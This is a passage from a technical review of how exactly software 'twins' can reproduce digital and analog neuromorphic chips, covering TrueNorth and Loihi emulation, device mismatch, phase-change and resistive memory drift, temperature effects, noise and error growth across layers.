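IBM planned for exact emulation when it designed TrueNorth, a digital chip with about a million neurons. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong et al., 2012) describes a simulator that is functionally equivalent to the chip. To make this possible, the designers avoided analog neurons and chose random number generators whose seeds the user can set. Dharmendra Modha, who helped develop the simulator, writes that the two matched down to individual spikes. This equivalence let IBM develop applications before it had any chips and helped engineers check the chip's logic. Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug before manufacture, but nobody found one.

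Valancius, Richter and colleagues, a group outside IBM, rebuilt the TrueNorth design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure (*FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures*, 2020). They multiplied 100 random matrices, from 2×3 to 8×8, by random vectors on the FPGA and in Compass, and the results matched one-to-one. They also ran a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and its votes for each digit matched those in Compass.

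These tests compare two emulations, with no TrueNorth chip involved. If Compass had a mistake and the FPGA design shared it, the results would still match. The evidence that Compass matches the physical chip comes from IBM's own testing. Still, the match between the emulations shows that an emulator can have quite different circuits from the original. TrueNorth's cores use a controller with 269 internal states and no conventional clock, while the FPGA version has a clocked controller with eight states.

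A TrueNorth neuron resets without spiking if its potential falls below a negative threshold, but not if it lands exactly on the threshold. Valancius and colleagues also tried a version that resets in both cases. In matrix multiplication, this changes the number of output spikes unless the network has extra neurons to compensate. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed the same, so a twin tested only on digits could have the wrong rule without anyone noticing.

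### The fruit-fly brain on Loihi 2

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories used a much looser standard in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. They put a model of the fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. They then stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes and compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs with its rate in Brian.

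Comparing firing rates was a sensible way to check a brain model, because the random stimulus made spike times differ even between two runs of the Brian simulator. For an exact comparison, the researchers would have needed to give the chip and Brian the same random spikes and use the chip's integer arithmetic in Brian.

The researchers found two reasons why some groups of neurons fired too much or too little. First, the chip stored each weight in nine bits, which limited it to between −256 and 255, while the original weights ranged from −2,405 to 1,897. As a result, 1,091 weights were clipped to these limits, only 0.007% of the total but enough to raise the firing rates of some neurons. Second, the random spikes acted on a neuron's input current on the chip, but directly on its membrane potential in Brian. When the researchers copied both features of the chip in another ordinary simulator,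 its firing rates matched the chip's.

So the differences came from adapting the model to the chip and don't suggest that the chip was unpredictable. A twin has to start from the network that engineers loaded onto the chip, because the original model may differ from it in important ways.

The fly experiment also shows why an exact twin would be useful even for a digital chip. Each Loihi 2 chip had 992 counters for recording spikes but held about 11,500 neurons on average, so the researchers made neurons share counters. When two spikes reached the same counter in the same step, the counter recorded which neuron had fired for only one of them. This lost less than 0.1% of the spikes, but recording slowed the chip considerably. An exact twin could supply every spike from the logged inputs alone. Anyone who checked the twin against such recordings would have to allow for the missing spikes, which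 could otherwise be mistaken for errors in the twin.

### What breaks exactness in practice

Undocumented behavior is probably the main obstacle for anyone outside the company that makes the chip. Michaelis and colleagues had to work out Loihi's update order by observing the chip, and their emulator left out several features, including neurons that adapt their own thresholds and random noise in the synaptic current. Intel has published most of its Loihi software, but the parts that compile networks for the chips remain proprietary, according to Intel's *Lava Software Framework*. This could matter even if a network's weights are public, because each core of a Loihi 2 chip has its own random number generator. If the network uses random numbers, the twin's builder needs to know which neurons are on which core.

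Spikes also travel between cores and chips without a fixed order. The order doesn't affect the result if every spike due in a step arrives before the chip processes that step, because integers have the same sum in any order (as long as no running total exceeds what the hardware can store). Floating-point sums can depend on the order. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1.

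TrueNorth synchronizes its cores with an external signal, the tick (Carney, 2017), which comes 1,000 times a second. Every spike carries the number of the tick when it should take effect and waits in a buffer until then. If a spike arrives too late, the core drops it, raises an error flag and keeps running. A twin without such delays would still deliver the spike, and the two could differ from then on. An overseer who monitored the flags would at least know when to stop relying on the twin and reload it with the chip's current state.

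A hidden random number generator can make a chip impossible for outsiders to reproduce exactly, even if the chip repeats itself perfectly. When Loihi changes its own weights, it rounds some values up or down at random. The same configuration gives the same rounding every time, so repeated runs agree exactly. But Michaelis and colleagues didn't know how the generator worked, so they could match the chip's learning only approximately. The manufacturer could solve this by disclosing the generator's formula and seed, or by letting users set the seed, as IBM did.

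Finally, hardware can fail. Radiation or a faulty memory cell may flip a bit, and flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight turns 5 into 133. The twin wouldn't reproduce this error, because the error isn't part of F. Published figures on how often this happens in spiking chips are hard to find, but an exact twin would be good at detecting such errors, provided that they affected something the overseer recorded. A small mismatch with an analog chip could just be noise, but when the twin is exact and the recording is complete, even one mismatched spike means that something has gone wrong in the chip, the twin or the log.

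### Simulators for current chips

Several current digital chips have simulators, but not all are designed to reproduce the chip's state. SANA-FE, from the University of Texas at Austin and Sandia, estimates a neuromorphic chip's energy use and speed. That helps designers, but doesn't give an overseer an exact copy of the network's activity.

Xylo, a family of low-power digital chips from SynSense, has a simulator better suited to the purpose. SynSense's *devices.xylo.syns63300.XyloSim* documents a tool for running a Xylo network in software. According to PyPI's *xylosim*, the underlying program simulates networks with quantized numbers, which are limited to a fixed set of values. An exact match requires quantized numbers as well as the correct rounding and update order.

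Intel's Lava software includes a simulated Loihi 2 chip that runs on an ordinary processor. Rosen and colleagues used Lava for their worm model, but their comparison with NEURON didn't test whether the simulated chip is exact. Lava also has versions of its standard neuron and synapse that Intel calls bit-accurate with Loihi. But users of Loihi 2 can write their own neuron programs, as the fruit-fly researchers did, and a twin would have to reproduce each of those exactly. There appears to be no public test of a Loihi 2 simulator as strict as the one Michaelis and colleagues ran on the first Loihi. Someone with access to the chip could probably run one fairly easily, since the earlier test needed only 500 neurons.

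## Device mismatch and drift: errors in the twin's parameters

A digital chip's parameters are stored numbers that its twin can copy, but an analog chip's parameters, such as thresholds, time constants and synapse strengths, are physical properties of its circuits and have to be measured. The twin's values for them are always slightly wrong. Device mismatch makes the design value only roughly right for each circuit, and drift can make an accurate measurement wrong some months later.

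### From a wrong parameter to a wrong spike time

Take a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that starts at rest and receives a steady input. Let θ be the height of its threshold above rest, and let A be the height that its potential would reach if there were no threshold. The first spike comes after a time

T = τ · ln(A/(A − θ))

If A is 1.5 times the threshold, the neuron spikes after ln(1.5/0.5) ≈ 1.10 time constants. Now suppose that the twin has this threshold but the one on the chip is 10% higher. The chip's neuron spikes after ln(1.5/0.4) ≈ 1.32 time constants, so an error of 10% in the parameter has become an error of 20% in the spike time. The effect depends on how strong the input is:

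| A, as a multiple of the twin's threshold | Twin's first spike (time constants) | Chip's first spike (time constants) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1.79 | 2.48 | 39% |
| 1.05 | 3.04 | never | – |

When the input is weak, a neuron's potential is barely rising as it nears the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold takes much longer to reach. But a 10% error in the time constant shifts the spike time by 10% whatever the input. A twin is therefore least reliable for neurons that hover near their thresholds, and accurate threshold measurements matter most for those neurons.

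### Population models and chip-specific twins

A population model, which draws its parameters at random, is more realistic than a simulation without mismatch, but it predicts any single neuron less accurately. Suppose the thresholds on a chip vary with a standard deviation of 10%. If a simulation gives every neuron the average threshold, its typical error is 10%. If it draws random thresholds with the same spread, the simulated deviations are independent of the chip's, so the typical difference between a simulated neuron and its counterpart is √2 · 10% ≈ 14%. A chip-specific twin that uses thresholds measured to within 2% has an error of 2%.

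An overseer can still use a population model to estimate how many chips will misbehave. If 100 simulated chips all behave well, then probably fewer than about 3% of real chips will misbehave, provided the simulated errors have the same spread as the real ones. Only a chip-specific twin can show whether a particular chip will misbehave.

Researchers can build a population model before there is a chip. Xhameni and Lombardo (2025), in *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors*, measured individual memristors made from a new material and then simulated networks whose weights had the same imperfections. The simulated networks classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly. This result is a reason to build an array of these memristors, but there was no physical array to check the simulation against.

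### Calibrating one neuron on DYNAP-SE

*A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (Quintana, Maryada and colleagues, 2024) presents ARCANA, a simulator for the mixed-signal chip DYNAP-SE. Its equations come from the chip's circuits, and users can choose how much mismatch to add. On such chips, the standard deviation of each parameter is typically 10 to 20% of its average.

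A user sets a parameter on DYNAP-SE by choosing a coarse value from 0 to 7 and a fine value from 0 to 255, which a converter on the chip turns into a small current. Mismatch changes this current. Engineers cannot read the resulting value from the chip, so they have to record a neuron's activity with an oscilloscope and infer the parameter from the trace.

Quintana and colleagues did this by hand for one neuron. They adjusted the simulated leak until the simulated and recorded traces lined up. The traces matched well for a steady input, but less well when the input came through a synapse. They suggest that the cause may be the much smaller voltages, or stray capacitance that the simulation leaves out. They then assumed that all other neurons were within 20% of the calibrated one, and noted that a statistical analysis of the whole population would be more rigorous.

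Even under this assumption, the simulation could be badly wrong about many neurons. If a parameter follows a normal distribution around the calibrated neuron's value, a standard deviation of 10% puts about 5% of neurons outside the 20% margin, and a standard deviation of 20% puts 32% outside, or about 50 and 325 of DYNAP-SE's 1,024 neurons. Errors within the margin can also add up. In the simulation, the neuron whose input would bring it to 1.5 times its threshold spikes after 1.10 time constants. If the real neuron's input is 20% weaker and its threshold 20% higher, it never spikes. If both errors go the other way, it spikes after 0.59 time constants.

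Engineers can't remove these differences by tuning each neuron, because the 256 neurons in a core share most of their settings. A twin can account for the differences if engineers measure each neuron separately, which takes more work but doesn't require changing the chip.

Quintana and colleagues also trained a network in ARCANA to tell handwritten zeros from ones. When they transferred it to the chip, it got 99.11% of 2,115 test images right. This is good evidence that ARCANA is useful for designing networks, but weak evidence that the simulated neurons match the real ones, because the task is easy enough for a single layer with two output neurons. They also trained the network with random errors in its weights, which makes its answers less sensitive to the differences that an overseer would want the twin to get right.

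### Adding up the imperfections of BrainScaleS-2

A more detailed comparison comes from BrainScaleS-2. Göltz, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *DelGrad*, trained spiking networks to decide which of three regions of a yin-yang symbol a point belongs to. Some networks could adjust only their weights, while others could also adjust how long spikes take to travel. To find out why the chip made more errors than an ideal simulation, the researchers added its imperfections to the simulation one by one and trained the networks again each time. These are the median error rates for networks with 30 hidden neurons:

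| Version | Weights and delays | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal simulation | 2.60% | 3.20% |
| With the training settings used for the chip | 4.15% | 8.15% |
| + weights rounded to the chip's 6 bits | 5.05% | 9.60% |
| + fixed mismatch | 5.60% | 9.70% |
| + trial-to-trial noise | 7.90% | 12.50% |
| + jitter in the delays | 9.30% | – |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 7.40% | 13.95% |

Göltz and colleagues could tune the training settings separately for every network in simulation, but this would have taken too long on the chip, so they used one compromise for all networks there. This change in settings, which has nothing to do with the physics of the circuits, accounts for almost half of the gap between the ideal simulation and the chip for networks with weights only.

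Fixed mismatch adds only 0.55 percentage points in one case and 0.10 in the other, probably because each simulated network kept the same random errors throughout training and could adjust its weights to suit them. The network on the chip could do the same, because it trained with the chip in the loop. But this adaptation makes mismatch matter more for a twin, because the trained weights suit one particular set of circuits. If an overseer loaded them into a simulation with different mismatch, the network would probably do worse, and its neurons would spike at different times from those on the chip.

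With all the imperfections included, the simulated error rates are fairly close to the chip's, and the middle halves of the two sets of runs overlap. But for networks with delays, the simulation was closer to the chip before the researchers added jitter. A similar total error rate doesn't prove that each imperfection is the right size, because one that is too large can offset another that is too small.

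This simulation is also a population model. Göltz and colleagues measured the gap between resting potential and threshold across the chip's neurons, which they describe as easy. They then drew random threshold errors from a slightly wider distribution to allow for mismatch in the time constants and other parameters. In a chip-specific twin, each simulated neuron would need the value measured from its own counterpart. The agreement in the table is therefore between the error rates of separately trained networks, and no simulated neuron corresponds to any neuron on the chip.

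### Why engineers did not measure every synapse

Measuring thresholds is manageable because a chip has far fewer neurons than synapses. An earlier BrainScaleS machine had 196,608 neurons and 44 million synapses on a single silicon wafer. In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014), Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues studied how the hardware would distort three models of brain networks. They focused on synapses lost because the network didn't fit on the wafer, delays that users couldn't set, and errors in the synaptic weights.

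Test measurements indicated that engineers could not get the weight errors below about 20%. Petrovici and colleagues write that there were too many synapses to store calibration data for each one. A twin on a separate computer could easily store this data, since one byte per synapse comes to 44 megabytes. Taking the measurements would be harder. Measuring synapses one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, would take five days for the wafer, but only 22 minutes for the 131,072 synapses of a BrainScaleS-2 chip.

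Some of the wafer's errors would also have remained after any calibration. The machine kept its analog settings in memory cells that stored a slightly different voltage each time someone wrote to them. Reloading the same network therefore changed its parameters slightly, and a twin that used the old measurements would have been out of date.

Petrovici and colleagues tested their remedies on a detailed simulation of the wafer rather than the wafer itself. Like a twin, the simulation let them see information they could not read from the hardware, such as which spikes were lost or late. But it drew its weight errors at random, so it could not show which synapses on a real wafer were too strong or too weak.

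### Using other chips as a guide

If chips of the same design tend to have similar errors, engineers may not need to measure every device on each new chip. Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, tried this with optical chips that recognize handwritten digits. They first found one correction that worked well on average across 80 chips. For each new chip, they then measured its outputs for 32 fixed test inputs and used them to estimate a further correction.

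On 30 new chips, average accuracy was 80.41% without any correction, 92.69% with the shared correction and 93.36% with the individual one. The worst chip improved from 60.21% to 89.18% and then to 90.54%. The individual correction helped 27 of the 30 chips.

All of these chips were simulated, and the result depends on how Gao and Zheng generated the errors. For the largest type of error, a quarter of the variance came from a pattern identical on every chip, half came from a mixture of eight patterns whose strengths varied from chip to chip, and the last quarter was random for each device. A shared correction can remove the identical pattern, and a few test inputs can reveal the strengths of the other eight. Real chips with a larger share of random error would benefit less. Gao and Zheng describe the proportions as modeling choices, though they cite measurements of optical chips that show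 all three kinds of variation.

An early version of the method took measurements from each chip as input but gave nearly the same correction to all of them. The chip-specific part made up only 0.11% of the correction's size. A twin could fail in the same way, using data from an individual chip but in practice modeling only the population. One check is whether the twin predicts its own chip better than it predicts other chips of the same type.

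Accuracy was highest when the method could represent 63.5% of the variation between individual corrections. It was slightly lower at 91.4%, probably because 32 test inputs weren't enough to estimate the extra detail. Leaving out over a third of the variation is fine for a chip that only has to recognize digits, but an overseer who wants to know what a particular device is doing might need the missing part.

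### Errors that depend on the input

Measuring every device would still leave some errors in a memory array, because the devices affect each other. Current flowing through a wire uses up some of the voltage, so devices further along receive less. Suppose a column carries 100 microamperes through a wire with a resistance of 100 ohms. A device at the far end loses 10 millivolts, which is 5% of a typical reading voltage of 200 millivolts. The loss varies with the input because the input changes the current. An engineer who tested only one input would see what looks like a fixed error in the weight.

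A twin can calculate the voltage loss from the weights and the input. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, developed a fast way to do this for columns of 512 cells, updating the voltages every nanosecond as inputs switch on and off. Of the circuit effects they added to a simple model, voltage loss most improved its match with a detailed circuit simulation. That comparison did not use a chip, although they based the random noise of the memory devices on measurements. They also found that training a network with random noise protected it less well against voltage loss than against noise in the devices. Treating the loss as random would be a mistake in a twin too, because it would discard useful information.

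Some cells don't respond to programming and stay at their highest or lowest conductance. In simulations with *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a tool for evaluating chip designs, these stuck cells reduced accuracy more than ordinary mismatch or drift did. But a stuck cell is easy to include in a chip-specific twin once someone has found it.

Networks differ widely in how much mismatch they tolerate. Read and colleagues found that a small image classifier stayed reasonably accurate until the variation in its low-resistance cells reached 20%, while a larger one on a harder task got much worse at 5%. A vision transformer fell to 0% accuracy when the variation was 4% in one of the two memory states and 2% in the other, although using smaller arrays helped. Accuracy is a good test of the twin's weights when the network is this sensitive, but if the network tolerates 20% variation,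 the twin's weights could be wrong by that much and it would still give the right answers.

### How drift grows

Drift is best documented in phase-change memory. To lower a device's conductance, engineers melt part of the material and cool it quickly, which leaves that part disordered. The disordered part then slowly relaxes, and the conductance falls further. A power law describes this well:

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−v)

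Here t is the time since programming, G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀, and v is the drift coefficient. With v = 0.05, the conductance halves each time t grows a millionfold, since 1,000,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.50. Starting one second after programming, the first halving takes about 12 days and the second takes more than 30,000 years.

Because v differs between devices, a twin that multiplies all conductances by the same factor corrects only for the average drift. Suppose the average v is 0.05 and the twin doubles all measured values after 12 days to recover the original weights. A device with v = 0.04 then ends up about 15% too high, and one with v = 0.06 about 13% too low. The error for the device with v = 0.04 is already 9% after an hour and 12% after a day, but takes a year to reach 19%.

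These errors can be hard to detect from a column's output. If 500 devices contribute equally to the current in a column and each has an independent error of 14%, the total is typically wrong by only 14%/√500 ≈ 0.6%. A twin with hundreds of wrong weights could therefore predict the output accurately as long as the inputs use all the devices together. An input that used only a few of them would reveal the errors.

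### Comparing drift models with measured arrays

In *CiMBA*, Simon, Boybat and colleagues (2025) tested a drift model on a physical array of more than a million phase-change cells, as part of an effort to design a chip that turns a DNA sequencer's raw signal into letters. They first measured how the cells responded to programming and drifted, and entered the results into AIHWKIT, IBM's open-source simulator for analog memory. Then they programmed a trained network's weights into the array, measured the cells over one day and ran the network with the drifted values. The network's accuracy matched the simulator's prediction.

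A one-day test is more informative than its length suggests. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in time has the same effect, and a day covers almost two-thirds of the tenfold steps between one second and one year. But the test compares only accuracy, and a simulator can predict how much accuracy a network will lose without identifying which of its cells have drifted most. Simon and colleagues also warn that their proposed chip would have newer devices and would not behave identically, although they expect the same trends.

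Devices that drift less would make the problem smaller. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads and Energy Efficient Writes* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, August 2026) describes a phase-change device with a thin carbon film next to the memory material. During a read, most of the current avoids the disordered region and flows through the film, which hardly drifts. In one version, the median drift coefficient across 64 devices was 0.006. At that rate, a device loses 8% of its conductance over a millionfold increase in time. If a device's coefficient differed from the median by 0.002, applying the median correction would leave its conductance about 3% off over the same period.

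Syed and colleagues fitted the power law to repeated measurements of each conductance level and found that the drift coefficient v depends on the level. When the disordered region is larger, the film determines more of the conductance and the device drifts less. A twin therefore has to model how v changes with the stored weight instead of using a single value for the whole array. The researchers also ran matrix multiplications on the array, compared the results with an emulator that included the measured imperfections, and reported a precision of more than five bits for the hardware.

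Resistive memory, which stores a weight in the conducting paths through a thin oxide layer, can drift quite differently. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, used a statistical model from AIHWKIT in which each device's conductance shifts by a random amount. At time t, in seconds, the shift follows a normal distribution with

average = 0.089 · log(t) microsiemens

standard deviation = 0.042 · log(t) + 0.4118 microsiemens

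The model then multiplies the result by another random factor that varies by about 5% between devices. On average the conductance rises, whereas in phase-change memory it falls. The shift is as large for weak weights as for strong ones, so weak weights change more in proportion. The randomness is a bigger problem for a twin than the average shift, because subtracting the average would still leave most devices with sizable errors. Even after ten years, the standard deviation is more than two-thirds of the average shift.

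The model also gives only the distribution at each moment, so it doesn't specify whether a device that has shifted unusually far after an hour will still be unusual after a day. This is the same distinction as the one between reachset and trace conformance.

In simulations, this drift affected some networks much more than others. On a task with 100 categories, the accuracy of ResNet-20, an image classifier, fell from 69% to 49% after an hour, 35% after a day and 9% after ten years. The accuracy of BERT, a language model, fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after ten years on a test of recognizing paraphrases. An engineer who monitored only BERT's accuracy might not notice that its weights had drifted.

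Dong and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by adding small digital corrections trained on many random examples of drift. ResNet-20 recovered to 67% accuracy after ten simulated years. To check the method against real devices, they programmed all of ResNet-20's weights into five physical arrays with 655,360 cells in total. A week later, they read out every cell and ran the network in software with the measured values. The corrections again brought accuracy close to the original level.

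The readout is more useful than the corrections for a chip-specific twin because it records the state each cell on these particular arrays had reached. The corrections compensate for the average effect of drift and don't require knowing the state of individual cells, so a chip that uses them can keep giving good answers while its weights move away from those in the twin. The twin must also include the corrections and switch to a new set whenever the chip does.

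The *CiMBA* prediction, the main *VeRA+* simulations and the simulated memristor networks of Xhameni and Lombardo all use AIHWKIT, so they may share its errors. The measurements on physical arrays are much stronger evidence.

### Freezing the array at one moment

Simulators often calculate how far the devices have drifted by some chosen time and then hold the weights fixed while the network runs. Read and colleagues do this in NeuroSim. Users can let the devices drift at random or towards a particular state. In a small image classifier, drift towards the lowest conductance did the most damage and drift towards the highest did the least.

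Freezing the weights is usually harmless for a short run. One hour after programming, a phase-change device with v = 0.05 loses about 0.001% of its conductance in the next second. But it loses 3.4% between one and two seconds after programming, so a frozen twin would be a poor match for a chip that starts work immediately. It would also fail for the Peking University chip, which uses drift as part of its computation. A twin that runs alongside a chip for months has to keep updating its weights to account for drift.

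To track drift, the twin needs a record of when each device was last programmed. If engineers rewrite some of the weights after a year, the rewritten weights start drifting quickly again while the others hardly change. A single clock for the whole array would then give the wrong drift for one group or the other.

### Temperature

Temperature can change conductances faster than drift does. In the disordered state of phase-change material, warmth helps charges to move, and the conductance follows the Arrhenius equation:

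G ∝ exp(−E/(k · T))

E is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the material's conductance depends on temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Syed and colleagues measured activation energies of 0.29 electronvolts for the disordered material and 0.10 for the carbon film. Warming from 25 to 35 °C therefore raises the disordered material's conductance by about 44%, but the film's by only 13%. The average activation energy across 27 of their devices was close to the film's, as they had hoped.

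Even so, one degree changes the conductance of such a device by about 1.3%. Over a day in a room that warms by a few degrees, the change could easily exceed the drift. Unlike drift, it reverses when the chip cools. A twin can follow it if the chip has a thermometer and engineers have measured how each conductance level responds to temperature. Without a thermometer, they might mistake the effect of a warm afternoon for a permanent change and make the twin worse by correcting for it.

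Spiking chips are also sensitive to temperature. On DYNAP-SE, the time constants are proportional to the thermal voltage, which rises with absolute temperature. If nothing else changed, warming by 10 degrees would lengthen every time constant by about 3%. The currents that set the time constants may also vary with temperature, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

In neuron circuits, mismatch, drift and noise overlap. Göltz and colleagues explain that noise in electronic circuits is strongest at low frequencies. A slow fluctuation can look like a fixed offset during one experiment but have a different value in the next. Someone who measured the offset only once would mistake it for mismatch and build it into the twin, where it would soon be wrong.

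### What sets the recalibration interval

How long a calibration lasts depends on the error the overseer can accept and on how well the twin predicts drift. Suppose that engineers measure a phase-change device at time t₁ after programming, and that the twin's drift coefficient is wrong by Δv. The twin's conductance stays within a relative tolerance ε until roughly

t₂ = t₁ · (1 + ε)^(1/Δv)

With a tolerance of 5% and Δv = 0.01, t₂ is about 130 times t₁. A calibration one hour after programming lasts five days, and a second one at that point lasts about two years. If the twin instead keeps the weights fixed between calibrations and the device has v = 0.05, Δv is also 0.05, and each calibration lasts only until the device is 2.65 times as old as it was when calibrated. Covering the first year would then take ten calibrations instead of two. In both cases the intervals lengthen as the device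 ages, so monthly calibration would be too infrequent at first and more frequent than necessary later.

The accuracy of the measurement matters just as much. If the measurement is off by 3%, drift can add only about 2% more before the error exceeds the tolerance. With Δv = 0.01, the calibration then lasts until the device is 7 times as old as it was at calibration, instead of 130 times. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results may therefore save more work than it adds.

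Dong and colleagues used a similar approach to decide when their chip needs a new correction. Starting at one second, they increased the simulated time by a factor of 1.5 at each step, which gives 48 possible correction times over ten years. They added a correction whenever the average accuracy minus three standard deviations fell below a limit. They needed only 5 corrections when they accepted a 5% loss of accuracy, and 11 when they accepted 2.5%. Halving the accepted loss roughly doubled the number of corrections, as the formula for phase-change memory would also predict.

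An overseer could not adopt their schedule as it is, because it depends on the network's accuracy. BERT lost so little accuracy in ten years that a generous limit on accuracy loss would never have triggered a correction, even though its weights kept drifting. A twin's schedule should depend on the error in whatever the overseer wants to inspect, such as individual weights or membrane potentials, and this will often require more frequent calibration.

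Rewriting the weights makes a calibration out of date at once, and so does a change in temperature. Even for the improved devices of Syed and colleagues, a twin that ignores temperature would exceed a 5% tolerance after about four degrees of warming. Engineers can plan for rewriting and measure the temperature, but some changes come without warning, so it is safer to recalibrate whenever the residuals grow as well as on a schedule.

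## Noise and instability: how small errors grow

Frequent calibration can keep a twin's parameters close to the chip's, but it can't remove noise, which is different on every run. Even a tiny error can grow as it passes through the layers of a network or around a loop of connected neurons. How far ahead a twin can predict a chip's behavior therefore depends less on the size of its errors than on whether the network amplifies or damps them.

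### Noise that a twin can imitate but not predict

Several physical processes make analog circuits noisy. Heat moves electrons at random, so the voltage on a capacitor fluctuates with a standard deviation of √(k · T/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. For a one-picofarad capacitor at room temperature, that is about 64 microvolts. Small currents are uneven because charge arrives one electron at a time. Defects in transistors also trap electrons and release them later, which causes slower fluctuations.

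A smaller capacitor takes less energy to charge but is noisier. More broadly, *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2024) notes that minimizing a device's power generally lowers its signal-to-noise ratio. The chips that save the most energy may therefore be the hardest to predict.

A twin can add random numbers with the same distribution as the chip's noise, but it can't reproduce the particular values, which depend on electron motion that nobody measures. Adding these numbers makes the twin worse at predicting a single run, and raises an otherwise perfect twin's typical error by a factor of √2. Simulated noise is useful, however, for estimating how often something happens over many runs.

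In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), Wright, Onodera and colleagues built a detailed noise model for a device that computes with laser pulses. They ran each of many inputs about 40 times and recorded how much the outputs varied and which ones rose and fell together. Then they trained a neural network to predict this variation for new inputs, and its predictions matched the measurements well. But the model predicts only the range of likely outputs, not the output of the next pulse.

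Another of their devices, a one-transistor circuit, was much noisier. Its outputs for two identical inputs differed by nearly 20% of the average output size. Even a perfect model of the circuit's average response would therefore miss individual outputs by about 20%/√2 ≈ 14%. Most of this noise came from the measuring equipment, which lost samples and had slightly irregular timing. An overseer who compares a twin with a chip has to allow for measurement noise too.

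### How noise affects spikes and answers

The damage from noise depends partly on where it enters a neuron. Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks*, added noise to the input current, membrane potential or output spikes of simulated leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The noise was either additive, with a constant typical size, or multiplicative, growing with the signal. With a threshold of 1, a single neuron already missed some spikes when the noise parameter had a standard deviation of 0.14. Under strong noise it missed up to about 30% of its correct spikes but added nearly as many false ones, so the total hardly changed.

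The researchers then trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. The network chose the digit whose output neuron spiked most often over 200 time steps, and it got 92.7% of test images right. When they added noise to the hidden neurons, multiplicative noise in the membrane potential lowered accuracy the most. Negative inputs could push a potential far below zero, where this type of noise is also large, and the neuron then stopped spiking. With a filter that kept the inputs positive, the most harmful type was additive noise in the input current. It lowered accuracy by about 5%, even when the noise was larger than the threshold, and the other types lowered it by 1% or less.

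A network that counts spikes can get many of them wrong without changing its answer. Noise mattered more in Göltz and colleagues' simulated BrainScaleS-2 networks, where it raised the error rate by two to three percentage points, perhaps because those networks rely on the timing of spikes.

Noise that was identical in all 20 hidden neurons did much less harm than independent noise. Shared noise should also be easier for a twin to follow. Engineers could measure a shared source, such as a ripple in the supply voltage, with one sensor, whereas independent noise would require a measurement at every neuron.

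### Growth from layer to layer

The network of Kolesnikov and colleagues had only one hidden layer, so it can't show how errors build up in a deep network. A simple calculation can. Suppose that each layer adds an error e and multiplies the error it receives by a factor g. After n layers, the total is

e · (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = e · (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

(for g = 1, it is simply e · n). With e = 1%, the results are:

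| g | After 5 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 13% | over 100% |

If g is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − g), which is 5% for g = 0.8, however many layers there are. If g is 1.5, the calculated error passes 100% at the tenth layer, where the twin's values bear little relation to the chip's. The table assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the error after five layers is then 6.7% for g = 1.5 and 1.6% for g = 0.8.

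Wright and colleagues give a similar example, in which each layer of a device computes 2x^1.1 and the model computes 2.01x^1.1. The model is off by 0.5% after one layer, 3% after five and about 30% after twenty.

Spiking layers have no fixed g. A small error in a neuron's potential doesn't affect the next layer unless it moves, adds or removes a spike, in which case the effect may be large.

### An accurate model that failed in training

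Wright and colleagues also found that a gap between simulation and reality ruined the results on a physical device. They encoded data and adjustable parameters in the spectrum of an infrared laser pulse and sent the pulse through a crystal, which mixed the frequencies and produced blue light. They digitally rescaled the blue light's spectrum and used it as the input for the next pass. After five passes, the brightest of seven bands in the spectrum was the network's prediction of which of seven vowels a person had spoken.

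Wright, Onodera and colleagues simulated the crystal with a neural network trained on measured inputs and outputs. They described this model as "remarkably accurate" in 2021, and as "very accurate" in the published version, *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022). Yet when they trained the five-layer vowel classifier entirely in simulation and moved it to the device, it got at most about 40% of the vowels right, compared with 14% for guessing. It reached 93% with physics-aware training, in which the real device produces every output.

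The gap between 40% and 93% includes errors that compounded through training as well as the model's prediction error. Each adjustment to the parameters depends on the previous ones, so training can lead to parameters for which the model is poor. Wright and colleagues consider this a bigger problem than the growth of errors through the layers. In a purely numerical version of the experiment, training on the model improved the results for about 300 passes through the data and then made them worse. After 800 passes, the parameters had drifted into a region where the model was especially inaccurate.

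When an overseer simulates a network that is already trained, errors don't compound through training, though they can still grow from layer to layer. But a problem similar to compounding in training could arise if the overseer used the twin to search for inputs that cause misbehavior. A long search may end at inputs that look dangerous only because the twin mispredicts the hardware's response to them.

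Training in simulation worked much better for a vibrating metal plate whose output was almost exactly proportional to its input. On handwritten digits, accuracy was usually a few percentage points lower than with physics-aware training, and about three passes of further training on the device closed the gap. Such a device is easy to model, but a chain of proportional layers can't compute anything a single layer couldn't.

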